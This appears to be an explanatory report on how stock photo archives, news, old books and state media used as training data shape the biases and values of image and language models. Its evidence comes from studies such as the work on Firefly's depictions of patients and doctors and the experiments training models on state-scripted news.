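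Agencies also differ in what they show as typical. Horton and colleagues found images of gels, the banded patterns from an older method of separating DNA, in 42% of Getty's pictures of genetic tests but only 6% of Adobe's. The double helix appeared in 4% of Getty's pictures and 42% of Adobe's. With 50 pictures from each agency, these differences are too large to be due to chance. The choice of agency could therefore affect what a model draws as a genetic test, as well as which people it draws.

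Some agencies have tried to show more difficult subjects. Getty Images' *iStock and Mind Share Partners launch new visual guidelines* announces advice on picturing mental health at work, and suggests that customers share "proactive strategies" for supporting it. The subject is unusual for stock pictures, but the mood is perhaps less so, because the advice focuses on the support a worker might get. The announcement doesn't show how many such pictures the archive holds or how often customers choose them.

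Babies' sleep is a more serious exception, because reassuring pictures of it often show something dangerous. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that babies sleep alone on their backs, on a firm surface with no loose bedding, to reduce the risk of sudden death. Burke's *Stock photos miss the boat on safe sleep environments* summarises a 2018 analysis by Goodstein and colleagues of about 1,590 pictures from the three leading stock sites. Only 79 (5%) showed a sleeping baby with all the basic recommendations followed. Almost half included a blanket. A blanket probably makes a cot look warm and cared for, much as Metzger and Braun think soft fabrics do in pictures of the dying.

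This subject also allows a comparison with the open web, which is rare in research on stock pictures. In *Infant Safe Sleep Practices as Portrayed on Instagram*, Chin, Carlin and colleagues (2021) judged 1,563 Instagram pictures against the same organisation's advice.

| Feature | Stock sites | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| On side or front, among babies lying down | 49% | 44% |
| Bedding contrary to the advice | 71% | 75% |
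| Consistent with the advice | 5% | 7.5% |

The two sources look much alike. The last row slightly overstates how safely Instagram shows babies sleeping, because 95 of its 117 safe pictures showed a cot with no baby in it. The criteria also differed, since Chin and colleagues checked for strangulation risks as well. Kanits, L'Hoir and colleagues (2023), in *#sleepingbaby on Instagram*, found a similar pattern in a Dutch sample, where 5.9% of 514 pictures followed the Dutch advice. A developer that replaced Instagram pictures with stock photographs would probably change little about how its model draws a sleeping baby. The premise that licensed archives differ from the web looks doubtful on this subject.

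Neither source seems to match what parents do. In *Inconsistency of infant caretakers' visual exposome with safe infant sleep recommendations* (2024), de Visme, Pinhas and colleagues pooled studies of stock sites, Instagram, magazines, news and nappy packaging, and estimated that 85% of pictures break at least one recommendation. In recent research from four countries, parents' own practices were unsafe at rates of 19% to 34%. Part of the gap may arise because a picture fails if it breaks any one of several rules. Stock sites may also have improved. PetaPixel's *3 Out of 4 Stock Photos of Sleeping Babies Show 'Unsafe' Spaces* (2022) reports a later count by the parenting site BabyCenter in which 12% of pictures showed a baby on its stomach or side, far below the earlier 49%, but BabyCenter may have chosen and counted its pictures differently.

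### Is the missing trouble a bias?

Frosh, whom Metzger and Braun quote, describes the way stock images work as "overtly symbolic rather than documentary". Getty Images' *Creative images* likewise suggests that customers search its stock pictures for concepts such as innovation or emotions such as happiness. A hospice that puts a smiling patient in its brochure, for example, isn't claiming that its patients die smiling. On this view, complaining that stock photography leaves out despair misunderstands what the pictures are for.

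This is a good defence of the brochure, but stock pictures are also used in news and politics. Thurlow and colleagues found a smiling young woman with a laptop illustrating a *New York Daily News* story about cyberbullying. The *Irish Times* used the same picture of hands on a keyboard for a story that Irish teenagers were among the best at using the internet and another that teenagers weren't very internet-savvy. Opponents of abortion used generic pictures in their campaign during Ireland's 2018 referendum.

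Training takes the pictures even further from their original purpose, since a caption such as "palliative care patient with nurse" doesn't indicate that the photographer meant to reassure a customer. Whether the missing grief is a bias therefore depends on what the archive is compared with. It may be close to ideal as a sample of what hospices want to print, but it is probably badly skewed as a sample of how people die. The second comparison is the relevant one for a model that people will ask to draw all sorts of things.

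Commercial purpose also explains some gaps better than others. Few customers would pay for a picture of a frightened patient, but opticians and restaurants advertise too, so it is harder to explain why only eight of 1,361 parents with visible faces wear glasses, or why almost none sits in a restaurant. Companies that sell cots likewise have every reason to want pictures of safe ones. Photographers may be repeating the pictures that sold before, though none of these studies tested that.

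The evidence on poverty and disagreement is thinner than criticism of stock photography might suggest. None of the studies coded whether people looked poor or were arguing. The earlier health searches recorded signs of wealth in only about one picture in nine, so most of those pictures did not show obvious luxury. The closest measures of disagreement are how rarely people showed negative expressions or looked at each other, but a couple can disagree without doing either.

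The searches also used neutral terms. An archive that returns smiling patients for "palliative care" may still hold many pictures of weeping relatives under "grief". If so, a model trained on the whole archive could depict grief when a user asked for it, but would be less likely to include it unprompted in a picture of a hospice.

### What news pictures would add

Editorial collections would supply some of what is missing, such as pictures of real protests and evictions, but the need for model releases largely keeps them out of archives such as the one behind Getty's generator. Thurlow and colleagues' study partly tests whether editors prefer a less cheerful mix. In a sample of pictures from news stories about teenagers and technology, 45% of the expressions were positive and 9% negative, compared with 73% and 1.5% in the stock sample. The news pictures also hid the face much more often (39%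 against 8%).

But this compares editors' choices with an agency's most popular results, not an editorial archive with a commercial one. Since 73% of the news pictures with a known source came from image banks, the banks probably hold more sombre pictures than their first 200 results suggest.

Adding news photographs could also introduce a different skew. Getty describes its editorial pictures as covering news, sport and entertainment. A factory closure may count as news, but a family cutting back on food or a tired parent answering emails while feeding a baby usually doesn't. A developer that combined stock and editorial collections might get stock pictures of contented everyday life and news pictures of exceptional trouble, but still few pictures of ordinary trouble. This is an inference from how the collections are organised, since nobody seems to have coded an editorial archive for the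 same features.

Pictures commissioned to fill a particular gap may do more to represent everyday scenes. Dinour and Shefchik point to a US Breastfeeding Committee gallery with more than 10,000 images of how communities can support breastfeeding. Free public collections aren't necessarily a substitute. The image library of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention contained two breastfeeding pictures when Dinour and Shefchik wrote.

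## What licensed and out-of-copyright text teaches language models

Licensed text reflects the choices of the people who produced it, such as whom news editors decided to interview and which manuscripts publishers decided to print. Out-of-copyright text is free to use, but most of it is old and reflects the assumptions of its time. Researchers have counted the people in news stories and, in a few experiments, trained models on news or old books to see how this changes the models.

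### Who appears in the news

The largest count comes from the Global Media Monitoring Project, whose volunteers have coded one day's news every five years since 1995. *Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) reports the results for 6 May 2025, when teams in 94 countries coded 30,049 stories and the 58,563 people in them. Women made up 26% of the people in newspapers and on radio and television, and 29% of those on news websites. In 1995 the figure for print and broadcast news was 17%, and most of the rise came before 2010.

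The choice of topics accounts for part of the imbalance. Women were 22% of the people in stories about politics, the largest category, and 15% of those in sport, but 36% in science and health. Most of the world's generals and cabinet ministers are men, so editors aren't the only reason for the low share of women in political news. Macharia and colleagues say that reality can't explain 65% to 75% of the gender inequality in the news. That estimate seems to come from correlating countries' scores for gender equality in the news with their scores for gender equality more widely. But the variation that such a correlation leaves unexplained doesn't measure how far the news departs from reality.

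A language model learns which words go together, so the roles women and men play in stories may matter as much as how many of each appear. Women were 73% of the people identified in the news as homemakers or parents, and journalists portrayed women as victims about twice as often as they did men. When women appeared in newspaper stories, though, reporters quoted them directly about as often as they quoted men.

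The worldwide average may exaggerate the gender imbalance in the news that AI companies buy. Many of the known deals are with American publishers, and women were 40% of the people in North American print and broadcast news, against 19% in Asia and the Middle East. Back issues would lower the figure, because women were only 16% of the people in newspapers in 1995, 17% in 2000, 21% in 2005, 24% in 2010 and 26% in each survey since. An archive with equal amounts of news from all seven survey years would have about 22%.

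One day's news can also be unusual. The cardinals were about to meet to elect a pope, which may partly explain why women's share of social and legal news, a category that included religion, fell from 32% in 2020 to 27%.

Crawlers have been copying news sites for years, so none of this shows that licensed news differs from the web. Print and broadcast news differ from news websites by three percentage points for women and by slightly more for ethnic, religious and other minorities (5% against 9%). No one appears to have applied the same coding to forums, shops and blogs, which make up much of the rest of a web scrape.

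Scrapes are also changing as publishers withdraw from them. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that websites' terms of service now restrict crawling for 45% of C4, a widely used web dataset, with high-quality sources affected most. A developer that licenses a newspaper may therefore be paying to keep text it once scraped for free. In that case, licensing would keep its model's training data much the same, while the data of developers that don't pay would change.

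### What filters remove from web text

There is much less evidence about the people in the books that developers have licensed or bought, and no count comparable to the one for news. There is some evidence about the web text those books are compared with, because developers filter it before training. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024), developers usually block whole websites, delete pages that contain words on a list, or score each page with a small model called a classifier. The makers of C4 deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, including pages that discussed an insult without using it against anyone.

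Arnett and colleagues cite earlier findings that filters aimed at pornography also remove some LGBTQ+ text and African American English. A newspaper archive probably has little dialect either, since copy editors standardise what reporters write. Replacing a filtered scrape with licensed news might therefore change the amount of dialect less than replacing unfiltered web text would.

### Why free text is usually old

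For older books, American copyright generally lasts 95 years from publication, so in 2026 anyone can use those published up to 1930. Most European countries protect a work until 70 years after its author's death. A novel from 1920 is therefore free to use in the United States, but if its author died in 1960, it stays protected in most of Europe until the end of 2030. Under both rules, almost nothing by living authors is free to use unless they gave up their rights or shared their work under an open licence.

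Common Corpus, which Langlais and colleagues assembled from freely usable sources, is the largest dataset of this kind, with about 2 trillion tokens. Its six collections range from government documents to computer code. Much of the text is recent, including financial documents from as late as 2024 and scientific papers published under licences that allow reuse. Most of the old text is in the collection of books and periodicals, much of which dates from the 18th and 19th centuries.

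The age of the text therefore depends on the subject. A model trained only on Common Corpus could learn about company accounts from recent documents, but much of its text on courtship, servants or raising children would come from people who died long ago. Langlais and colleagues suggest that the old books could make a model's creative writing less bland. They note that more than 30% of requests in a set of a million ChatGPT conversations involved creative work such as stories, role-play and poems. But requests for stories leave many details open, such as who cooks dinner, and a model could easily fill them in with old defaults.

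Common Corpus differs from a web scrape. When Langlais and colleagues checked the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, a big web dataset, less than 2% of the pages and 1% of the site names overlapped with Common Corpus. The premise that licensed or free collections have different content from the web is better supported here than it was for stock photographs, although text from different sites can still express the same outlook.

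### Judging old text with modern tools

Toxicity filters built for the web can be poor at finding prejudice in old books. Arnett and colleagues tried an existing classifier on a sample of Common Corpus, and it did badly. It tended to give higher scores to passages with many capital letters, and words such as "fear" and "army" raised the score even in harmless passages. Word lists also flag harmless text. In one set of historical newspapers, "bitch" always meant a female dog or another animal.

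Scanning causes part of the trouble. Libraries use optical character recognition (OCR) to turn photographed pages into text, and it misreads letters, producing errors that are rare in the clean web pages a classifier is trained on. The language has also changed. Someone who learned to recognise contempt from today's comment threads could easily miss it in a courteous Victorian essay on "the inferior races", and a classifier presumably could too. The examples from Arnett and colleagues are all false alarms, so they don't show how often classifiers miss such contempt.

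To build a better filter, the team took 2 million passages from 13 collections in nine languages and had Llama 3.1 score each from 0 to 3 on five scales: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. They trained a classifier, Celadon, on part of the results. Violence scored highest, partly because Llama flagged almost any description of a violent event. On each of the other scales, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0.

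That figure is surprisingly low for text from the age of empire, and it should be treated with caution because people annotated only 15 passages to check the model and the instructions set a high bar for the top score. The larger problem is that toxicity is a poor measure of norms. A novel in which every doctor is a man and every wife stays at home could score 0 on all five scales. A developer could therefore remove the openly hateful text and still leave a model with old assumptions about social roles.

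Arnett and colleagues propose rewriting the worst passages instead of deleting them, and returning the "detoxified" versions to the collection. This could introduce modern assumptions as well as modern standards of polite language. The same can happen when a web-trained model writes captions for licensed photographs.

### Further training on news and social media

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran one of the closest causal tests of whether a source of text changes a model's values. The two models they used, RoBERTa and GPT-2, date from 2019 and are tiny by current standards, but the design is still useful. They trained each copy of a model further on one of six collections of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. The collections were about the same size and all copies of a model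 started out identical, so the added text should explain any differences between them. The team also removed hateful posts to test whether clean text could shift a model too.

They measured the shift with the political compass test, in which people agree or disagree with 62 statements, such as "Mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers." RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of answering questions, so the researchers gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". The answers are converted into two scores from −10 to 10, one running from socially liberal to socially conservative and the other from the economic left to the economic right.

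Training RoBERTa on social media moved its social score by an average of 1.60 points, or 8% of the 20-point range, while training it on news moved the score by 0.64, or about 3%. News had the larger effect on the economic score (0.90 against 0.61), perhaps because newspapers write more about the economy. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right, but most of the shifts were small. The big exception was RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 when the model was trained on left-leaning Reddit forums.

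That exception is hard to reconcile with the average, because a shift of 6.00 in one of the three Reddit collections would make the average at least 2.00 even if the other two had no effect. Feng and colleagues may have let shifts in opposite directions cancel out, in which case the averages of 1.60 for Reddit and 0.64 for news understate how far individual collections moved the model. The two averages don't show that licensed news is two and a half times safer than scraped forums.

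The date of the text also mattered. When the team split the collections at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, models trained on the later text usually ended up further from the political centre than those trained on the earlier text. So a licence covering only a newspaper's older issues could affect a model differently from one that also covers recent issues.

How a model fills in a blank after a political slogan is weak evidence of its values, and critics have complained about the test's vague wording and Western focus. Feng and colleagues therefore also trained copies of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The copy previously trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on posts attacking Black people and 85.6 on posts attacking men, while the copy trained on right-leaning news scored 88.8 and 86.9. Differences of about one point wouldn't be obvious to a user, but they show a change in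 how a model performs a practical task as well as in how it responds to slogans.

In the same paper, Feng and colleagues suggest that books could be the reason BERT and its relatives, including RoBERTa, gave more socially conservative answers than the GPT models. Their explanation, which is often repeated, is that early models relied heavily on a dataset called BookCorpus, and that older books are less liberal than the modern web. Even if older books are less liberal, this would be a poor explanation, because BookCorpus consists mostly of self-published novels from this century. The later GPT models had also gone through post-training, which the researchers mention as another possible cause.

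### How much real training sets differ

Feng and colleagues deliberately chose partisan collections. Ordinary training sets may be much more alike, and Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) give some evidence for this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They used language models to classify samples from the datasets behind three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Only about 5% of documents in the main training data had a political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in a test on news articles, so the real ratios could be higher.

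The balance of opinion on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, was similar across datasets that different teams had collected and filtered. OLMo 3's developers used a broad collection first and a smaller, higher-quality one later, and the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning content hardly changed (1.77 in the first, 1.66 in the second). Ceron and colleagues suggest that curation may have only a limited effect on a dataset's overall politics. These results are limited evidence against the idea that changing the sources must change the norms, because none of the datasets was a licensed archive.

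The study also found a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation, between the opinions in the training data and the opinions the models expressed on the eight issues. This is consistent with the claim that models get their political opinions from their training data, but it doesn't establish it. There were only eight issues, and the models were also trained on the other 95% of the documents, which may shape political opinions even though they don't contain any.

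### Experiments with state media

The strongest recent evidence concerns text that governments give away. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open web dataset, contain long passages matching news scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. That is 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but the share ranged from about 3% to 24% among those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had reached the dataset through copies elsewhere. A developer that declined to license a newspaper, or blocked its website, could therefore still train on its sentences.

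Waight and colleagues then gave a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese, further training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news with the same mix of topics and dates
- random web pages from CulturaX, excluding both kinds of news

After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave answers to questions about China that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted state news or web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news described the system as a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

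This design separates the effect of which events are covered from the effect of how they are described. The scripted and unscripted articles covered similar events at similar times, so the difference between the two models comes largely from how the articles described them. Feng and colleagues' experiment could not separate these effects because left-leaning and right-leaning outlets cover different stories as well as taking different views of them. A model trained on a licensed archive could therefore learn to judge topics differently from one trained on a scrape, even if both sources covered the same topics.

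The link to commercial models is less direct. In 75.3% of comparisons, research assistants judged GPT-3.5's answers about China more favourable when the question was in Chinese than when it was in English. They saw no difference for questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations, and that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

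Their findings also matter for licensing because developers may rely more on free text when other text becomes expensive. Many commercial publishers now restrict crawlers, while governments have strong reasons to allow them. State media already has a large presence in languages with few other sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles, estimates that such outlets supply up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

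### Models that have read only old text

If a collection's norms pass into a model, the effect should be easiest to see in a model trained on no modern text, and several such models now exist. Historians want them because a current model asked to imitate the past may include today's knowledge and assumptions, a risk that *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes. Others like them for legal reasons. The programmer Simon Willison calls models trained entirely on licensed or out-of-copyright data "vegan models".

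Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026), and Kocur built a Polish equivalent (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026). Both papers also describe other teams' models.

| Model | Latest text | Training text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion tokens | 7.24 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest version) | 1918 | 6.7 billion tokens | 349 million |
| Ranke-4B (several versions) | 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens | 4 billion |
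| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 260 billion tokens | 13 billion |

Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce the prejudices of the period, including antisemitic statements. Luo and colleagues likewise warn that TypewriterLM may produce offensive content. These warnings are the most direct evidence that models learn old attitudes from old text, but neither paper reports how often prejudice appears, or what the models generate about women's work, religion or punishment. There doesn't seem to be a published measurement of attitudes for Ranke-4B or Talkie-1930.

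The two teams did measure whether the models stay within their period. Kocur found that the largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on period words, which means it gave the newer words a probability roughly nine times lower for each character or so. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM predicted descriptions of events after 1913 less well than descriptions of earlier ones. Both tests measure vocabulary and knowledge, so a model could pass them while expressing almost any opinion.

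One of Luo and colleagues' tests comes a little closer to measuring a model's sense of what is normal. In HellaSwag, a model has to choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. The team selected scenes that didn't depend on modern life and used a current model to rewrite them in the style and setting of the period before 1800, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The models' choices therefore depended on their training text, but the rewriting changed the prose and the setting together, and Luo and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to style.

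It is also hard to keep modern values out. TypewriterLM learned something about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 because some library records date a journal by its first issue, which let later volumes into the training data. Luo and colleagues point out that leaked social values would be much harder to spot than leaked facts. Modern values can also enter during post-training, since developers usually use modern models to write the example answers. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues built every answer from words in a historical source. Talkie-1930's developers used feedback from a modern AI model, so the way it answers may be partly modern.

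Even a model trained on no text from after 1913 would not represent 1913 as a whole. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's text, so nearly all of it is writing that publishers chose to print and librarians chose to keep. The Polish collection is mostly periodicals, but it lacks those of the National Library, which holds the best of the period's press, because the library's system required a login when Kocur was collecting text in summer 2026. A free archive's contents depend on what its collectors can access, much as a stock agency's depend on signed releases from the people pictured.

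People in the past also disagreed with one another. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) used a language model to classify speeches from Hansard, the parliamentary record, which is also a small part of TypewriterLM's training text. Hostile sexism was concentrated in speeches against women's rights. Speeches in favour had more benevolent sexism, which flatters women while treating them as delicate or in need of protection. The researchers are cautious about these labels because sexism is hard to classify, for both people and models. If the pattern is right, a model trained on the debates would learn from arguments for women's suffrage, but often in terms that few supporters of equality would use today.

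### When the archive is a small part of the mix

Modern models train on old and licensed text alongside far more text of other kinds. Recent models with published training sizes, such as DeepSeek v3 and Qwen 3, trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, according to Langlais and colleagues. TypewriterLM's whole collection would be less than half a per cent of that. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* points out that today's chatbots have already trained on some old text, including Victorian advertisements and medieval Persian poetry, as well as on Reddit.

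A very small share of the training text has little effect on an overall average. Suppose half a per cent of a model's text comes from old books in which 98% of doctors are men, and in the rest 60% are. If doctors come up equally often in both, the combined figure is 60.2%. But if the old books supply half of the text about village doctors, the figure for village doctors is 79%. State-scripted news, for example, makes up 1.64% of the Chinese documents overall but up to 24% of those on certain political subjects. A small archive is therefore most likely to matter for subjects or languages with little other text.

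A model can also learn that different norms belong to different kinds of writing. It might pair "the doctor" with "he" after Victorian prose and do so much less often after text from a hospital website. Researchers can't test this with models trained only on old text, because those models have seen no modern writing. If models do learn this distinction, old books in the training data might affect the ghost stories a model writes but not its career advice.

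The experiments with added text have a different limitation. Feng and colleagues and Waight and colleagues both gave their models the new documents after the main training run, undiluted by other text. The same documents might have had much less effect if they had been scattered through trillions of tokens. Some developers, however, save selected text for late in training. According to Ceron and colleagues, OLMo 3's developers used the last 10% of its pre-training computation on the smaller, higher-quality collection. Licensed news and books are natural candidates for this stage, but the leading developers haven't disclosed whether they use them there.

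## What image models trained on licensed pictures produce

In the experiments with news and state media, researchers changed a model's training text and measured how its answers changed. No one seems to have published an equivalent experiment with licensed pictures. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who gave Adobe's Firefly and its competitors the same requests and counted the people in the resulting images. Those counts depend on the training pictures, how the model learned from them, and what the developer did to the output afterwards.

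### Copying, weakening and amplifying

An image generator can copy the proportions in its training pictures, move closer to an even split, or amplify a skew. In the earlier example of amplification, women made up 25% of the engineers in the data but only 10% in the output. Researchers need to search the training pictures to find out which has happened, so the best-known comparisons use early versions of Stable Diffusion and the public scrape LAION-5B.

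Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, collected 1.83 million LAION-5B pictures of people in about 150 occupations and used a classifier to label each person as male or female. They then prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a photo of the face of a person in each occupation, such as a firefighter, designer or coach. The model amplified the gender skew in 56% of the occupations, reproduced it in 22% and weakened it in 22%. It also created skews in some occupations, such as teaching, that were close to evenly split in the data.

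The gender bias could also have come from CLIP, which Stable Diffusion uses to process requests and which OpenAI trained on a different collection. Friedrich and colleagues found that CLIP placed pictures of men closer to engineering and pictures of women closer to caregiving, but they couldn't tell how much each component contributed. Getty's generator also uses a web-trained encoder, which makes it hard to separate the encoder's effect from that of the licensed pictures.

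Some of the amplification may also come from the way researchers choose training pictures for the comparison. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied 62 occupations with this measure:

amplification = |women's share of output − 50%| − |women's share of training pictures − 50%|

Compared with a random sample of the training pictures whose captions named the occupation, Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified the gender skew by an average of 12.57 percentage points. But many captions also mention the person's gender, particularly when it is unusual for the job. Captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. A request for "a mechanic" is more like the captions that don't mention gender, and comparing the output with only those pictures reduced the average to 8.66 points. Further limiting the comparison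 to captions worded most like the request reduced it to 4.35 points, so about two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared.

The same mismatch explains the result for engineers. Seshadri and colleagues found that women were 40% of the engineers in pictures whose captions named a gender and 10% in pictures whose captions didn't. These percentages imply roughly the following numbers for every 10,000 training pictures of engineers.

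| Caption | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a gender | 2,000 | 3,000 | 40% |
| Doesn't name a gender | 500 | 4,500 | 10% |
| All | 2,500 | 7,500 | 25% |

The generator had copied the pictures whose captions were most like the request. This matters for stock archives because their keywords usually cover gender and ethnicity. If captions name the gender of nearly everyone, the few pictures without a gender label could determine what the model produces when a request doesn't specify gender, and the gender balance of the whole archive would be a poor predictor. In *firefly is incredibly biased to stereotypes*, Firefly customer sedesign (2025) reported getting only men for "business work team" and mostly Black women for "non-traditional work team". We would expect this if photographers labelled only the less conventional teams as unusual, but it is a single anecdote.

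Smith and colleagues define amplification as a shift away from the training data, but some researchers use "amplify" for a comparison with real workforces. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, concludes that commercial generators amplify occupational stereotypes. Men appeared in 93.0% of the pictures of mostly male jobs, although they hold an average of 81.1% of those jobs in the United States. But men were also over-represented in mostly female jobs (22.5% of pictures, 17.0% of workers) and in mixed ones (68.3% against 49.8%). If the generators had exaggerated each job's stereotype, they would have drawn too few men in mostly female jobs, not too many.

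There is less evidence on how the racial mix of the data affects the output. Girrbach and colleagues could predict most of the gender bias in early Stable Diffusion models from simple counts, but their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired their test words with pictures of non-white people. Studies of Firefly also disagree most about race.

### Two conflicting counts

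In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (Wiegand, Jung and colleagues, 2025), doctors and medical researchers asked four image generators for face photos of patients with each of 29 diseases. They collected 80 pictures per disease from each generator, apart from a few that the companies' rules or software blocked, and two raters judged each of the 9,060 pictures. White people made up 87% of Firefly's patients, 78% of Midjourney's, 68% of those from Microsoft's Bing Image Generator and 28% of those from Meta's Imagine, compared with 20% of real patients in pooled data.

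Gandhi and colleagues got the opposite impression of Firefly from its pictures of eye doctors. In September 2024 they collected 250 pictures from each of four generators, asking for a "profile photo" of an eye specialist "in North America". Of Firefly's pictures, 54% showed men, 27% Asian people and 16% Black people. Of those from OpenAI's DALL-E 3, 79% showed men and 93% White people, and xAI's Grok-2 gave similar results. Among US eye doctors, 73% are men, 69% are White, 21% are Asian and 3% are Black.

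The raters put each eye doctor into one of four racial groups, so at most 57% of Firefly's eye doctors could have been White. The White share averaged 81% across all four generators, so Midjourney's must have been about 80% or more.

| | Patients | Eye doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Firefly, White | 87% | 57% at most |
| Midjourney, White | 78% | About 80% or more |
| Reference distribution, White | 20% | 69% |
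| Firefly, men | 49% | 54% |
| Midjourney, men | 42% | 57% |
| Reference distribution, men | 52% | 73% |

The conflict comes partly from the reference distributions. Wiegand and colleagues used worldwide patient data, which few generators could match without drawing mostly Asian, Black and Latino people. But Firefly's output also changed, with a White share at least 30 percentage points lower for eye doctors than for patients, while Midjourney's share hardly differed. The change from patients to doctors is therefore unlikely to explain the gap unless it affected Firefly differently.

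### How Adobe corrects Firefly

Adobe acknowledges in *Building with everyone is just building better* that early Firefly models reinforced stereotypes, and that requests for a "CEO" or a "doctor" often produced a limited set of identities. The company says it then analysed more than 200,000 images and prompts and improved its keywords and training sets.

Adobe also changed how Firefly handles requests. *Harm and Bias Evaluation and Solution for Adobe Firefly* (Li, 2024), a set of slides by an Adobe engineering manager, lists "increasing variety during prompt inference" and different strategies for different regions. According to Adobe's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI*, the regional strategies assign values to how common different skin tones are in each region, so a vague request such as "woman" should return people who resemble the local population.

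In *Bias in human images prompt* (2024), an Adobe employee logged in from Singapore reported a bug: Firefly defaulted to the local ethnicity and gave no option to choose a mixed group. *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others*, from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, describes a small test in which Firefly matched the flags behind a presidential candidate to the user's country, Spain or Germany. AlgorithmWatch also inferred that Firefly was rewriting requests to vary skin tone and gender.

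The kind of correction determines how much of the archive's influence remains. Suppose an uncorrected generator draws women as 20% of engineers, and the developer adds "woman" to 30% of requests. Women's share becomes 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.20), or 44%. If a different archive had produced a default of 10%, the same correction would give 37%. The difference between the archives shrinks from ten points to seven, which a tester could still detect. If the developer instead names a gender in every request, choosing "woman" half the time, both generators will draw 50% women and the output will no longer show the difference.

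A correction can also apply where it makes no sense. In March 2024, *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that Firefly had drawn Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the American constitutional convention of 1787. When Albergotti asked for an old white man as a comic-book character, one of the four results matched and the others were a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. Google had switched off the image tool in its Gemini chatbot a month earlier after similar complaints.

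These errors are more likely to have come from similar corrections than from the training data, because Firefly and Gemini were trained on very different collections. Albergotti inferred this from the pictures and from how such systems usually work. Adobe replied that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events" and that it could fix problems by retraining the model or adjusting filters, but it didn't describe the correction. The Decoder's *Firefly follows Google's footsteps in creating AI images that distort historical reality* reports that Meta's generator made historical errors too.

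The complaints go back to May 2023, when a customer who wanted an elderly white man for a comic got one Black, one Hispanic, one Asian and one white character. So Adobe was probably correcting for ethnicity well before Wiegand and colleagues collected their pictures in 2024, which makes their figure of 87% White harder to explain.

### Why the patients and the eye doctors differ

The training data could explain some of the gap. Agencies have commissioned diverse pictures of professionals, so a stock archive might show a wide range of people as doctors while still showing mostly White people as patients. No one has published the counts needed to check this for Adobe's archive.

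Wiegand and colleagues suggest a different explanation, presuming that the generators learned from large public collections of internet pictures in which White people are over-represented. That description fits Firefly's training data poorly. Of the four generators, the one that relied most on licensed data produced the highest share of White patients. This is evidence that licensing doesn't guarantee diverse output, but it doesn't show that the licensed pictures caused the result.

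Different versions of Firefly may also explain the gap. Gandhi and colleagues used Firefly Image 3 for their pictures of eye doctors. Wiegand and colleagues made their pictures of patients with the newest version in February 2024 and again in October, when they added pictures while revising their article. Since the October pictures came after those of the eye doctors, steady improvement in Firefly can't explain the whole gap unless most of the patient pictures date from February. Wiegand and colleagues don't separate the two batches in their article.

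The user's location fits both results better. Gandhi and colleagues work in Canada and put "in North America" in every request, so Adobe's regional correction should have produced a mixed group. Many of the institutions behind the study of patients are in Munich and Berlin. Wiegand and colleagues used eight computers and 16 accounts to limit the influence of user data, but don't report where the computers were. If the computers were in Germany, the regional correction might have favoured White people.

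In *Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen*, itsf999 (2025), a white European customer, complained that Firefly's pictures of groups contained mostly people of colour. An Adobe employee replied in August 2025, confirming that Firefly uses location to choose ethnicities. Another European user hadn't seen this pattern. Either the location rule doesn't always work as Adobe intends, or other parts of the request can override it.

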